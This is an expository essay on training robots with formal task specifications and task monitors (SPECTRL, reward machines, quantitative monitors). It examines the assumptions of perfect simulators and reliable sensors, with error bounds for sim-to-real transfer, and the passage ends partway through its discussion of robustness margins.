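# Perfect simulators and reliable sensors: two assumptions in training robots with formal task monitors

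## How a robot learns a task from a formal specification

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Robotics researchers often run this process in a simulator, a program that computes the robot's position, speed or fuel level after each action. Writing a good reward by hand is hard for a task with several stages and several prohibitions. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have replaced the hand-written reward with a formal statement of the task. A compiler turns the statement into a small automaton, the task monitor, which tracks the robot's progress and determines the reward.

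The usual model of the robot's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. For a drone, the state might be its position and remaining fuel, and the action a velocity. The policy is the learned rule that chooses the next action. A rollout is a record of the states and actions from running the policy for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Training means generating many rollouts, scoring them, and adjusting the policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, towards higher scores. The learning algorithm can do this without knowing the transition probabilities, because the simulator supplies the rollouts.

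A badly written reward makes the agent optimise something other than the task. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, repeat the well-known example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward only for picking up rubbish and so may learn to make a mess first. A specification is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch by stating the task formally, in a way that is true or false of each rollout.

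### A language for tasks

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, presented a tool called SPECTRL in 2019. Their paper *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) shows the whole process on a small example, in which a robot must reach target q and then target p while avoiding an obstacle O and keeping its fuel above zero. They suggest picturing a quadcopter that flies out to photograph something and returns to its owner without hitting a building or running out of battery.

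The user starts with predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the state. "Reach q" holds when the robot is less than one unit from q in every coordinate. "Avoid O" holds when the robot is outside the region O. Any function from states to true or false will do, and the user can join predicates with "and" and "or". Four constructs then build specifications:

- "achieve b" is true of a rollout if some state in it satisfies b;
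- "φ ensuring b" is true if the rollout satisfies φ and every state along the way satisfies b;
- "φ₁; φ₂" is true if some step divides the rollout into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂;
- "φ₁ or φ₂" is true if the rollout satisfies at least one of the two.

The drone's task becomes `achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)`. "Achieve" corresponds to "eventually" and "ensuring" to "always" in temporal logic, the standard formal language for statements about sequences of events.

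A reward of 1 for rollouts that satisfy the specification and 0 for all others would give the learning algorithm little to learn from, because an untrained policy almost never completes a multi-stage task by accident and nearly every rollout would score 0. SPECTRL therefore also uses the specification to compute a numerical score for each rollout. The score of "reach q" is 1 minus the distance to q, the score of "avoid O" is the distance to O, and the score of the fuel condition is the fuel left. Each score is positive exactly when its predicate is true. "And" takes the minimum of two scores, and "or" takes the maximum. "Achieve" takes the maximum over the steps of the rollout, and "ensuring" takes the minimum of the task's score and the constraint's score at every step. For a sequence, the score at a given dividing step is the lower of the two parts' scores, and the sequence's score is the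 maximum over all dividing steps. The final score is positive if and only if the rollout satisfies the specification.

Li and colleagues had already used this kind of score as the reward, with specifications written in a language they called truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). In their example, the specification is "eventually s is below 10", and s is 11 at the first step of a run and 5 at the second. The margins, 10 minus s, are −1 and 5. The score is the larger of the two, 5, and because it is positive, the run passes. They used this method to train a simulated three-joint arm and to teach a real Baxter robot to place toast.

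Jothimurugan and colleagues needed more than the score because it is calculated from a finished rollout, using the best moment at which to count q as reached. During the rollout, the policy must direct the robot towards either q or p, and the robot's current position is not enough to determine which.

### The task monitor

The monitor supplies the missing information. It is a finite automaton with a few numerical registers attached, and the compiler builds it from the specification much as a text-search program turns a search pattern into an automaton. For the drone it has four monitor states. In state 1 the robot has not yet reached q. In state 2 it has. State 3 is an intermediate stop whose purpose is to make sure that the constraints hold before the task continues. In state 4 the robot has reached p as well, and the task is over. Four registers record how well things have gone:

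| Register | Starting value | Content |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | score of "reach q" at the step when the monitor leaves state 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | score of "reach p" at the step when the monitor enters state 4 |
| x₃ | infinity | smallest distance to O so far |
| x₄ | infinity | lowest fuel level so far |

The reward in state 4 is the minimum of the four. Suppose the robot passes 0.4 units from q, never comes closer than 0.7 to the obstacle, ends 0.2 units from p and has 2 units of fuel left. The registers read 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 2, and the reward is 0.6. Had the robot clipped the obstacle, x₃ would have dropped to 0 and stayed there, and the reward could not have been positive. (The minimum compares distances with quantities of fuel, so the user's choice of units affects which term training pushes on.)

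SPECTRL then trains the policy on an augmented state with three parts: the robot's own state, the monitor state and the register values. The right action at a given position depends on whether the robot has already been to q, and an MDP policy based only on position cannot take that history into account. Adding the monitor state puts the relevant history into the state, so the problem is an MDP again and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. SPECTRL uses a separate small neural network for each monitor state.

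At each step, the policy outputs both a movement and a choice among the monitor transitions whose conditions currently hold. The choice matters because a robot may spend several steps inside the box around q, and the monitor allows any of them to count as the moment of arrival. Counting the first step saves time, but waiting until the robot is nearer the centre earns a higher x₁.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that a rollout satisfies the specification if and only if some way of pairing it with monitor moves earns a positive reward. A run that breaks the specification therefore cannot earn a positive reward, which guards against the mess-making robot, at least as far as the specification captures what the user wants. The theorem concerns single rollouts and does not guarantee that training will find a good policy. It also assumes that the predicates are functions of the true state.

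### Credit for unfinished tasks

As described so far, a rollout that ends anywhere short of state 4 earns minus infinity, which teaches the policy no more than a zero would. SPECTRL replaces this with partial credit (researchers call the technique reward shaping). For an unfinished rollout the compiler asks two things: how far along the monitor the robot got, and how close it came to triggering the next transition. With $q_T$ for the monitor state at the end of the rollout, the shaped reward is

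$$\max_j \alpha(s_j, q_T, v_j) + 2C_u\,(d_{q_T} - D) + C_\ell .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the score of the easiest condition for leaving the current monitor state, and the maximum runs over the steps since the robot entered that state. In state 1, for example, $\alpha$ is 1 minus the distance to q. The depth $d_{q_T}$ is the length of the longest path from the start of the monitor to the state where the rollout ended, and $D$ is the greatest depth of any state. The user supplies the constants $C_u$, an upper bound on the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$, a lower bound on the reward of any finished rollout.

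The constants give each stage its own range of scores. In the drone's monitor, the depths are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A rollout stuck in state 1 scores between $C_\ell - 7C_u$ and $C_\ell - 5C_u$, one stuck in state 2 between $C_\ell - 5C_u$ and $C_\ell - 3C_u$, and one stuck in state 3 between $C_\ell - 3C_u$ and $C_\ell - C_u$. Every finished rollout scores above $C_\ell$. A rollout that reaches a later stage therefore never scores lower than one stuck at an earlier stage, however close that one came to advancing. By Theorem 3.2, this holds in general, and shaping never reverses the order of two rollouts that the original reward ranked.

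Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged when actions have certain outcomes, but Jothimurugan and colleagues claim only that it works well in practice when outcomes are random. They aimed to maximise the probability of satisfying the specification, whereas training maximises the average shaped reward. When outcomes are random, the policy that maximises one can differ from the policy that maximises the other.

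The formulas also affect safety. A rollout that reaches q cleanly, cuts through O on the second leg and still arrives at p ends in state 4 with a reward of 0. A rollout that stays clear of O but stops just short of p ends in state 3 with a score below $C_\ell$, hence below 0. Both fail the specification, as Theorem 3.1 requires, but training favors the one with the collision because its reward is higher. This ordering is harmless for a policy that can do the task perfectly, but it teaches a policy that can't to put reaching p ahead of avoiding O.

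### The 2019 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a point-like robot in a two-dimensional simulation. The robot starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel and has 40 steps. Each action is a velocity of at most 1 in each coordinate, which the simulator adds to the position, plus Gaussian noise. Fuel burns in proportion to speed and to the distance from the vertical axis. The obstacle is a square two units wide in the middle of the direct route. It exists only as a predicate, so the equations of motion don't stop the robot from driving through it.

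The first of the seven specifications requires the robot to reach (5, 10) while avoiding the square, and the second adds the fuel constraint. The third requires a return trip. The fourth lets the robot choose between two intermediate points on the way to a final one. The last three require it to visit three, four and five waypoints in sequence, respectively. The baselines were TLTL and the constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu's algorithm for learning under constraints.

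Jothimurugan and colleagues claim a success rate of at least 97% on every task. All five training runs came close to 100% on the first five specifications, but only four of the five did on the two longest, so the method can reach 97% but not every run does. The published learning curves leave out the best and worst of each five runs and average the other three. The baseline TLTL did about as well on some runs of the simpler tasks, though it learned more slowly on two of them. Another baseline, CCE, got worse once the fuel constraint was added. Both did poorly on the long waypoint tasks because the correct action at (5, 0) depends on whether the robot has already visited (5, 10), and the baselines' policies took only the current state as input. These results are good evidence that the tasks need memory, but weaker evidence for this particular kind of memory, since no baseline had any.

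A last test used cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. The specification required the cart to move right and come back without letting the pole fall. SPECTRL learned the task, TLTL learned it more slowly, and CCE did not learn it.

### Reward machines and the labelling function

Much of the later literature uses the reward machine, a close relative of SPECTRL's monitor that dates from 2018. A reward machine is a task monitor in the form of a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, possibly some terminal states, a rule that gives the next state, and a rule that gives the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that someone has to program the rewards, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learning algorithm.

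The running example is a grid-world office where the agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to a second state. If the agent then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the machine stops and gives no reward.

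The machine gets facts about the world, such as where the coffee is, from a separate component called the labelling function. At each step, this function takes the state before, the action and the state after, and returns the set of predicates (called propositions in this literature) that are now true. The next machine state depends only on the current machine state and that set. The labelling function is a few lines of code in a simulator, but on a robot it could be a sensor or a trained classifier. SPECTRL has no component of that name, but its predicates serve the same purpose.

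Jothimurugan and colleagues name two differences between their task monitor and a reward machine. Their compiler builds the monitor from a specification the user writes, whereas the user of a reward machine draws the automaton. Their monitor also has registers that hold real numbers, while a reward machine has only its finite set of states. Researchers have since written translators from several formal languages into reward machines, so the first difference is now smaller. A third difference is that SPECTRL's policy chooses among the transitions that the predicates allow, whereas in a reward machine each set of true propositions leads to exactly one next state.

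Because the machine is deterministic and its code is known, the learning algorithm can take one real step and compute what the reward and next machine state would have been from every other machine state. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee therefore still learns how to get to the office. In one test, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" had to run back and forth between two points. With this method, it averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training. When Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the same underlying algorithm without the method for 30 million steps, over more than three days, the cheetah did no better than random.

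All of this depends on correct labels, which is an idealisation. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still includes a "(perfect) labelling function" among its basic definitions.

### Quantitative reward monitors

A more recent design combines the two approaches. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, November 2025) describes monitors for LTLf[F], a temporal logic over finite runs in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. The labelling function now returns a degree instead of a yes or no. For cart-pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly as the pole tilts, reaching 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. Negation is 1 minus the value, "and" is the minimum of the values it joins, and "eventually" and "always" are the maximum and minimum over time.

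The compiler builds a monitor with registers, as SPECTRL's does, but this monitor gives a reward at every step. Its reward register always holds the value of the formula on the run so far. Adalat and Belardinelli object that SPECTRL's raw reward is minus infinity until the last monitor state, that the shaping used to fix this needs bounds from the user, and that one network per monitor state may not scale. The first objection matters less for SPECTRL as tested, because its learning algorithm, augmented random search, scores whole rollouts and gains little from step-by-step reward. Such reward is a real advance for the many algorithms that do learn from individual steps.

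They also keep the reward at zero or at a fixed penalty for the rest of the run once the robot violates a safety formula, whatever reward the other monitors would have given. A robot that cuts through an obstacle can no longer gain reward by reaching its goal. This largely removes the incentive SPECTRL's partial credit creates to finish the task despite a collision.

Adalat and Belardinelli ran tests in twelve simulated environments, from small grid worlds to a two-legged walker. In each, they compared the environment's hand-written reward with rewards from a true-or-false monitor and from the quantitative monitor. They measured task completion averaged over the whole of training, a score the agent never saw. The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one in eleven environments, often by a point or two but sometimes by much more, as on the pendulum (72% against 45%). It lost by 59% to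 62% on Frozen Lake, a small grid world, which does not fit their statement that it consistently matches or outperforms the simpler monitor. The hand-written reward did best in nine of the twelve environments.

The most striking gap was on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, where the scores were 95% and 5%. But the quantitative specification there also rewarded upward speed and put five times the weight on reaching the goal, so the comparison does not isolate the scoring method. Adalat and Belardinelli say the gain depends on how good a measure of progress the designer can write. In grid worlds, distance to the goal can be misleading because it does not account for the walls in between.

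In Adalat and Belardinelli's definitions, the policy acts on the robot's state combined with the monitor state. They argue that such a policy needs no further memory, but the argument seems to require the combined state to include the registers as well, as it does in SPECTRL. The monitor state, as they define it, advances in the same way whatever the labels are, so only the registers record what has happened.

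### The monitor on the deployed robot

A policy trained with SPECTRL still needs the monitor after training, because it takes the monitor state and the registers as inputs and cannot choose an action without them. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore combine the policy and the monitor in the finished controller, which has an internal memory that starts at the monitor's first state with the initial register values. At every step, the policy reads the robot's state and this memory and outputs a movement and a monitor transition, and the controller updates the memory accordingly. A policy trained with a reward machine likewise needs the machine's current state, but a policy trained on the TLTL score alone can run without a monitor.

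The monitor must therefore check its transition conditions at run time too, which requires knowing whether the robot is within one unit of q, how near the obstacle is and how much fuel is left. In the simulator these values are exact, because the program stores the position, map and fuel level as variables. The construction assumes that the values will be just as accurate in the real world, and that the world will move as the simulator did. A real drone has a position estimate from satellite signals or a camera, a range reading to the building and a battery gauge. Its monitor moves from "fly to q" to "fly to p" when those readings meet the condition.

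## The two assumptions and why researchers make them

Most work on task monitors assumes that the simulated robot moves as the real one would and that the robot's sensors correctly detect whether each predicate is true, usually without stating either assumption exactly.

### The simulator assumption

Write $P_s(s' \mid s,a)$ for the simulator's probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and $P_r(s' \mid s,a)$ for the world's. The simulator assumption is that

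$$P_s(s' \mid s,a) = P_r(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } s',$$

where the state includes every variable that can change whether the specification holds. Position and fuel belong in it because predicates mention them. Wind appears in no predicate, but it pushes the drone, so it belongs there too, as does the drone's weight, which determines how far the wind pushes it. A simulator can therefore violate the assumption by getting a probability wrong or by leaving a variable out.

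The assumption matters because of how rollouts get their probabilities. With $D$ for the distribution of starting states and $\pi$ for the policy, a rollout $\zeta$ has probability

$$\Pr(\zeta) = D(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid \zeta_{0:t})\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

If the simulator and the world share $P$ and $D$, and the policy receives the same inputs in both, each rollout has the same probability in both. The policy then satisfies the specification equally often, so a policy with a 97% success rate in simulation has the same success rate in the world.

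In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider an exact copy of the world neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences between simulation and reality. They call those differences the reality gap and distinguish them from the performance gap $|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)|$, the difference between the average discounted rewards that one policy earns in simulation and in reality. For a policy trained with a task monitor, the equivalent of a small performance gap is satisfying the specification with about the same probability in both. This is a weaker requirement than an exact copy, but it concerns a particular policy, so researchers can't check it until they have trained that policy.

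### The sensor assumption

Let $p(s_t)$ be the true value of predicate $p$ at step $t$, and $\hat p_t$ the value that the robot computes from its sensors. The sensor assumption is that

$$\hat p_t = p(s_t) \quad \text{for every predicate } p \text{ and every step } t.$$

Researchers who work on reward machines call this a perfect labelling function. SPECTRL's monitor needs correct numbers as well as correct yes-or-no answers, because its registers hold distances and fuel levels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also requires predicates whose labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the run ends. For example, if the reward depends on the coffee still being hot, a perfect coffee detector is not enough when no predicate covers temperature.

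A weaker condition than reliable sensors would also be enough. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that uncertainty about a predicate matters only when it affects the monitor state. For example, a robot on its way to fetch coffee can wrongly detect the office without harm, because detecting the office doesn't change the monitor state until the robot has the coffee.

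Assuming that sensors are reliable is different from assuming that they are simulated realistically. Aljalbout and colleagues define a perception gap as the difference between simulated and real sensor readings. A simulator that reproduced every error of a satellite receiver would have no perception gap, but the readings would still sometimes place the drone within one unit of q when it was not. Training with realistic errors may help a policy handle bad readings, but it doesn't make the readings correct.

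### Practical reasons

The most obvious reason to train in a simulator is that learning takes many trials. Antonova and Cruciani (2017), in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, note that several successful deep-learning algorithms for control were not designed to learn from few samples, and that simulation may be the only feasible place to run them. The 30 million steps that Toro Icarte and colleagues used for one run of their simulated cheetah would take a physical robot, acting ten times a second, about 35 days without a break. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. They also make it trivial to start again. The program resets SPECTRL's robot by setting three numbers, whereas somebody on an airfield has to carry the drone back and refuel it.

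Running an untrained policy on a real robot is also dangerous. In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) write that learning mostly stays in simulators because real data is scarce and harmful actions have consequences. A policy that has not yet learned to respect an "ensuring" clause is likely to break it on some rollouts. SPECTRL's simulated robot can pass through an obstacle and continue to its next rollout, whereas a real quadcopter that hit one would need replacing.

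The simulator also gives researchers direct access to the true state. According to Da and colleagues, the simulated observation usually is the state, whereas a real robot's observation is incomplete. A robot that cannot observe its state directly faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which it has to infer the state from what it observes. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a POMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP when the sensors deliver the full state without noise. They add that rewards in simulation often rely on privileged data, such as exact collisions, that no instrument on the real robot provides. When a few lines of code can read the predicates off the true state, the sensor assumption holds by construction until someone moves the policy to hardware.

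### Theorems and the division of labour

Some of the reasons are mathematical. SPECTRL's guarantee that only successful rollouts can earn a positive reward is stated for predicates that are functions of the true state. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) cites a proof that adding the monitor state makes the task Markov again, but that proof uses the monitor state the labelling function produces. Li and colleagues prove that if the agent loses access to the labelling function, the task becomes a POMDP whose hidden state includes the monitor state.

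Methods that learn the reward machine from recorded runs depend on correct labels even more directly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* warns that detection errors lead to incorrect machines. Suppose a detector misses the coffee on a successful run. The record then shows that the robot went to the office and received a reward of 1. An algorithm that assumes the record is correct has to build a machine in which coffee is optional. If another run produced the same record but earned no reward, no machine fits both.

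A last reason is that researchers want to study specifications separately from perception. They seldom argue for this explicitly, but the separation is built into their definitions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) starts from the transition system, the standard object of software verification, whose definition includes a labelling function alongside the states and actions. This works for a computer program because anyone can inspect its variables. Adopting the definition let roboticists work on languages, monitors and rewards while leaving others to work out how a camera recognises a door. I think this is a reasonable way to divide a hard problem, as long as someone eventually combines the parts.

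### Guarantees that depend on a model

Proofs about a finished policy lean on the simulator assumption, though to different degrees. Manganaris and colleagues compare the main verification methods by the specifications they can handle and by what they take for granted:

- Methods that translate the environment into a finite set of discrete states can check the widest range of specifications. They require known dynamics and a faithful discrete model, which Manganaris and colleagues call unrealistic in most cases.
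- Reachability analysis computes which states the robot could get to and checks that none is unsafe. Versions that push whole sets of states through the equations of motion need a highly accurate, deterministic model, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated systems. Some newer versions learn from experience instead of equations, but they typically need a great deal of simulated experience.
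- A barrier function assigns a number to each state, negative where the robot is safe, in such a way that the robot's motion can never carry it past zero. Researchers can fit one to sampled transitions without an explicit model. A good fit on a finite sample does not ensure that the property holds everywhere, so some add a separate step to verify it.
- Run-time monitoring evaluates the specification on behaviour as it happens. It needs no model of the dynamics unless the monitor also forecasts violations, but it cannot certify a policy in advance.

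A proof that uses a model applies to the robot only as far as the model matches the robot. If the real drone drifts in a way that the model's equations exclude, the proof no longer covers the drone, even though it remains valid for the equations.

### What simulators leave out

Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue the places where simulators and the world differ. Several bear directly on a task like the drone's:

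- **Contact.** Simulators typically reduce touching surfaces to points, simplified friction and spring-like forces. Real materials deform, and real friction changes with speed, so a grasp that holds in simulation can slip.
- **Actuators.** In most simulators a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly and in exact proportion. Real motors lag and have dead zones, and their gears have play. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter commands in ways the user cannot inspect.
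- **Delay.** Simulated communication is nearly perfect, while real links lose and delay messages. Some robots glide to a stop when the link drops for too long, and simulators almost never include that behaviour.
- **Batteries.** Simulators rarely model them. Voltage sags under load and varies with temperature and age, and the available torque falls with it.
- **Sensing.** Many simulators add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to each reading. Real errors depend on the surroundings and persist from one reading to the next. Simulators often omit the drift of inertial sensors and the reflections that distort satellite signals.

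SPECTRL's simulator omits a lot. For example, its velocity limit stays the same however little fuel remains, whereas a real drone near the end of its battery might not reach the speeds its policy commands. The experiment was meant to test whether a compiler and a learning algorithm work together, and a simple model is enough for that.

### How much does a simulator need?

A defender of the simulator assumption can reply that most omissions are harmless, since a simulator need only model what the task depends on. Antonova and Cruciani recommend this approach, with domain experts deciding what is relevant, and support it with an experiment. A Baxter robot had to rotate a tool held in its gripper to a chosen angle by swinging its arm and loosening or tightening its fingers. They wrote a simple simulator of a two-link arm, varied the friction by 10%, and added random delays of up to 10% to the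 arm and finger movements. The resulting policy needed no further adjustment on the real robot, where it succeeded in about 93% of 30 trials with the tool whose friction they had estimated and about 83% of 30 trials with a different tool.

The best objection comes from the same experiment. Policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator considered relatively high-fidelity, failed completely on the robot, which swung the tool in random directions and dropped it. Antonova and Cruciani attribute the failure to V-REP's oversimplified model of how the robot carries out commands, which they say researchers frequently overlook. Their own simulator also differed from V-REP in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate delay as the cause. But it does show that a detailed simulator can still lack something the task depends on.

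A formal specification helps a little here, because its predicates give the first entries on the list of relevant variables, but it does not list what influences those variables. The list can also change with the policy. A drop in battery voltage hardly matters to a slow drone but matters a great deal to one flying at its limit. Safety clauses make the list longer. An "achieve" clause has to be satisfied only once, but an "ensuring" clause must hold throughout, so a single rare gust at the wrong moment can violate it.

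Aljalbout and colleagues begin their procedure for moving policies to hardware with a simulation that represents all the relevant variables. The last two steps are to evaluate the policy in the real environment, then adjust the simulator and retrain. These steps matter largely because experts can't reliably name the relevant variables beforehand and discover some of them only by watching policies fail.

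### Who still assumes correct predicates?

Researchers have criticized the sensor assumption for several years. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) notes that most methods with structured rewards assume perfect labelling, which it calls unrealistic in many real settings. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) makes the same point about robots, whose sensors do the labelling function's job and are seldom perfect.

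Dewidar and Umili sort earlier work by what each method assumes. In six of the papers they cite, the agent observes the predicates perfectly, and in three it observes them with some noise. Other methods work without predefined predicates, for example by training a neural network to recognise symbols such as "key" or "door" in raw images. Most of these methods still need the task automaton in advance. Dewidar and Umili's own method learns the automaton as well, though in their simulated navigation tests they gave it the correct number of symbols.

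Methods that do without perfect predicates on the deployed robot may still need them in training. Li and colleagues hide the labelling function from the agent but assume that the agent receives the true rewards while it learns. Dewidar and Umili train their symbol recogniser on the observed rewards, which they treat as the ground truth. A reward machine computes the true reward from the true predicates, so the task must still be evaluated correctly throughout training. A simulator is the easiest way to do this, so these methods still depend on one of the conveniences that made the sensor assumption attractive.

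### How each failure reaches the monitor

The two assumptions can fail separately, but a failure of one can also cause a failure of the other. The drone's task gives an example of each case:

| What is wrong | Example | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics; the readings are correct | A gust that the simulator lacked carries the drone into O | Failure: the distance register x₃ drops to 0 |
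| The readings | The position estimate is off by three units, and the drone turns back before reaching q | Possibly success |
| The dynamics, and the robot estimates a predicate from the same model | Software calculates the remaining fuel from the simulator's consumption formula, and a headwind burns more | Fuel above zero when the tank is empty |

When only the simulator's dynamics are wrong, the monitor's record is still accurate. That does not save the drone, but its operators can tell from it that the policy failed and start looking for the reason.

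Wrong sensor readings corrupt the monitor's record of the task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a mining robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It treats a cell as gold whenever it estimates at least a 50% chance that the cell contains gold. This rule is right everywhere on the map except at one pyrite cell, to which the robot assigns a 60% chance of gold. If the robot digs there, its monitor records that it has gold, and a policy that relies on the monitor then sends the robot to the depot with pyrite. The monitor counts the delivery as a success, but the true reward is zero.

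The fuel example combines both problems, because the monitor has no independent measurement to check the model against. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* lists modelling errors alongside sensor noise as causes of wrong predicates. Replacing a yes-or-no reading with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible monitor states, does not remove the dependence on the model. In Li and colleagues' formula for the correct belief, the probability of each monitor state depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the sensors. If a robot calculates its belief with the simulator's probabilities, the simulator's errors will therefore affect its estimate of how much of the task it has done.

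## What goes wrong when the simulator is wrong

Suppose a drone's sensors are perfect, so its monitor always records the task correctly, but the simulator it was trained in gets its motion slightly wrong. A policy that satisfies the specification on 97% of simulated rollouts will then succeed at a different rate in the real world. The possible drop depends on how the simulator's errors build up over a rollout and on whether training has steered the policy towards them.

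### How small errors add up

The total variation between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Assume that for every state $s$ and action $a$, the simulator and the world are within $e$ of each other by this measure:

$$\max_A \left|P_s(A \mid s,a) - P_r(A \mid s,a)\right| \le e,$$

where $A$ is any set of next states. If $e$ is 0.005, an event such as "the drone drifts left" is at most half a percentage point likelier in one than in the other.

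Now run the same policy in both, from the same starting state. It is always possible to sample the two next states jointly, each with its correct probabilities, so that they coincide with probability at least $1-e$. If they do, the policy gets the same input in both runs and makes the same choice, and the argument applies again to the next step. The two rollouts therefore stay identical for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$. Identical rollouts either both satisfy the specification $\varphi$ or both violate it, so

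$$\left|\Pr_s(\varphi) - \Pr_r(\varphi)\right| \le 1-(1-e)^T .$$

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general result for Markov chains, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed. Their result requires the states of the two models to correspond only approximately. They also note that the bound is at most $Te$, which is easier to calculate mentally.

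SPECTRL's rollouts have 40 steps. With $e = 0.005$, $(0.995)^{40}$ is about 0.82 and the bound is 0.18, so a simulated success rate of 97% guarantees only about 79% in the real world. The guarantee is much weaker for longer rollouts. The four-legged ANYmal D robot in Singh (2026), *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, receives 50 commands a second, so 20 seconds of walking takes 1,000 steps. The same $e$ gives a bound above 0.99, and keeping the bound at 0.18 would require an $e$ of 0.0002. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) concludes that the bound is unsuitable for long horizons for this reason.

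Bian and Abate construct an example that meets the bound exactly, so no smaller bound holds in general. In a similar example with a drone, the simulator has no gusts, but in the real world every step carries a 0.5% chance of a gust that throws the drone into the obstacle. The drone never crashes in simulation but crashes on 18% of its real 40-step flights.

Most errors are less harmful than that gust. The proof assumes the worst as soon as a pair of rollouts differs at all, even by a millimetre in open air. It also uses the largest error over all states and actions, including many that the policy never reaches. It doesn't account for recovery, although a policy that detects a drift to the left can steer right. A real robot may therefore do much better than 79%, but the bound doesn't show whether it will.

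The bound gives no information for a simulator without random noise, because such a simulator puts all its probability on one next state. If the real drone ends up a millimetre away from that state, the event "the drone reaches exactly this state" has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 in the world, so $e$ is 1 and the bound is 1.

Noise in the simulator helps only with very small errors. If the position noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a small constant offset $\delta$ produces a total variation of about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$, so $e = 0.005$ allows an offset of only about one eightieth of $\sigma$. SPECTRL's simulator adds noise to the position but not to the fuel, so any error in its fuel formula makes $e = 1$ wherever the simulated robot burns fuel.

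### Margins

A different argument works for noise-free simulators, because it measures errors as distances. It assumes that the real state is within $h$ of the simulated one at every step. It also assumes that moving the robot any distance changes each predicate score by at most that distance. SPECTRL's distance and fuel scores have this property.

The score of a whole rollout combines these numbers using only minimums and maximums. If every number in a list changes by at most $h$, so do the list's minimum and maximum. The real rollout's score is therefore at least the simulated score minus $h$, so a rollout that scores above $h$ in simulation also satisfies the specification in reality. The example rollout from SPECTRL's drone task, which scored 0.6, would still satisfy the specification for any $h$ below 0.6.

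*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of score the robustness degree and describes it in the same way, with a high value meaning that the trajectory would have to change a lot before it violated the specification. The paper compares two paths through the same regions. One goes through their centres and scores 0.3, while the other only just enters one of them and scores 0.05. Both would count as successes in simulation, but if $h$ were 0.1, only the first would come with a guarantee.

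When the world is random, the same argument applies to pairs of runs with matching gusts. If the two runs in a pair drift more than $h$ apart with probability $\eta$, then

$$\Pr_r(\varphi) \ge \Pr_s(\text{score} > h) - \eta .$$

The probability on the right is usually lower than the simulated success rate, because the success rate counts every positive score, however small. For example, if a policy succeeds on 97% of simulated rollouts but scores above $h$ on only 90%, and $\eta$ is 2%, the guarantee is 88%.

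A monitor that works only with true-or-false labels gives no margin. It gives a drone 0.99 units from q the same label as a drone at the centre. The designer can add a margin by shrinking the targets and enlarging the obstacles by $h$ during training. A numerical score encourages some margin even without these changes. In two simulated navigation problems, Jones and colleagues found that policies trained to maximise average robustness satisfied the specification more often than policies trained directly to maximise the probability of success. They did not test either kind of policy in a world different from the training world.

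### Why nobody knows h

The hard part of the margin argument is finding $h$. This would be fairly easy for a robot that repeats a fixed list of velocities. If each step adds at most $\delta$ of position error, the error after 40 steps is at most $40\delta$. But a learned policy chooses commands based on the state, so once the real robot's position differs from the simulated one, the robot also receives different commands.

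Feedback can shrink errors or enlarge them. Let $L$ be the factor by which one step of policy and physics together stretches the distance between two nearby states. The error then obeys

$$h_{t+1} \le L h_t + \delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 40 steps, the error stays below 0.1 if $L$ is 0.9 because the policy steers nearby runs back together. The error can reach 0.4 if $L$ is 1, and 4.4 if $L$ is 1.1, which is more than twice the width of the obstacle.

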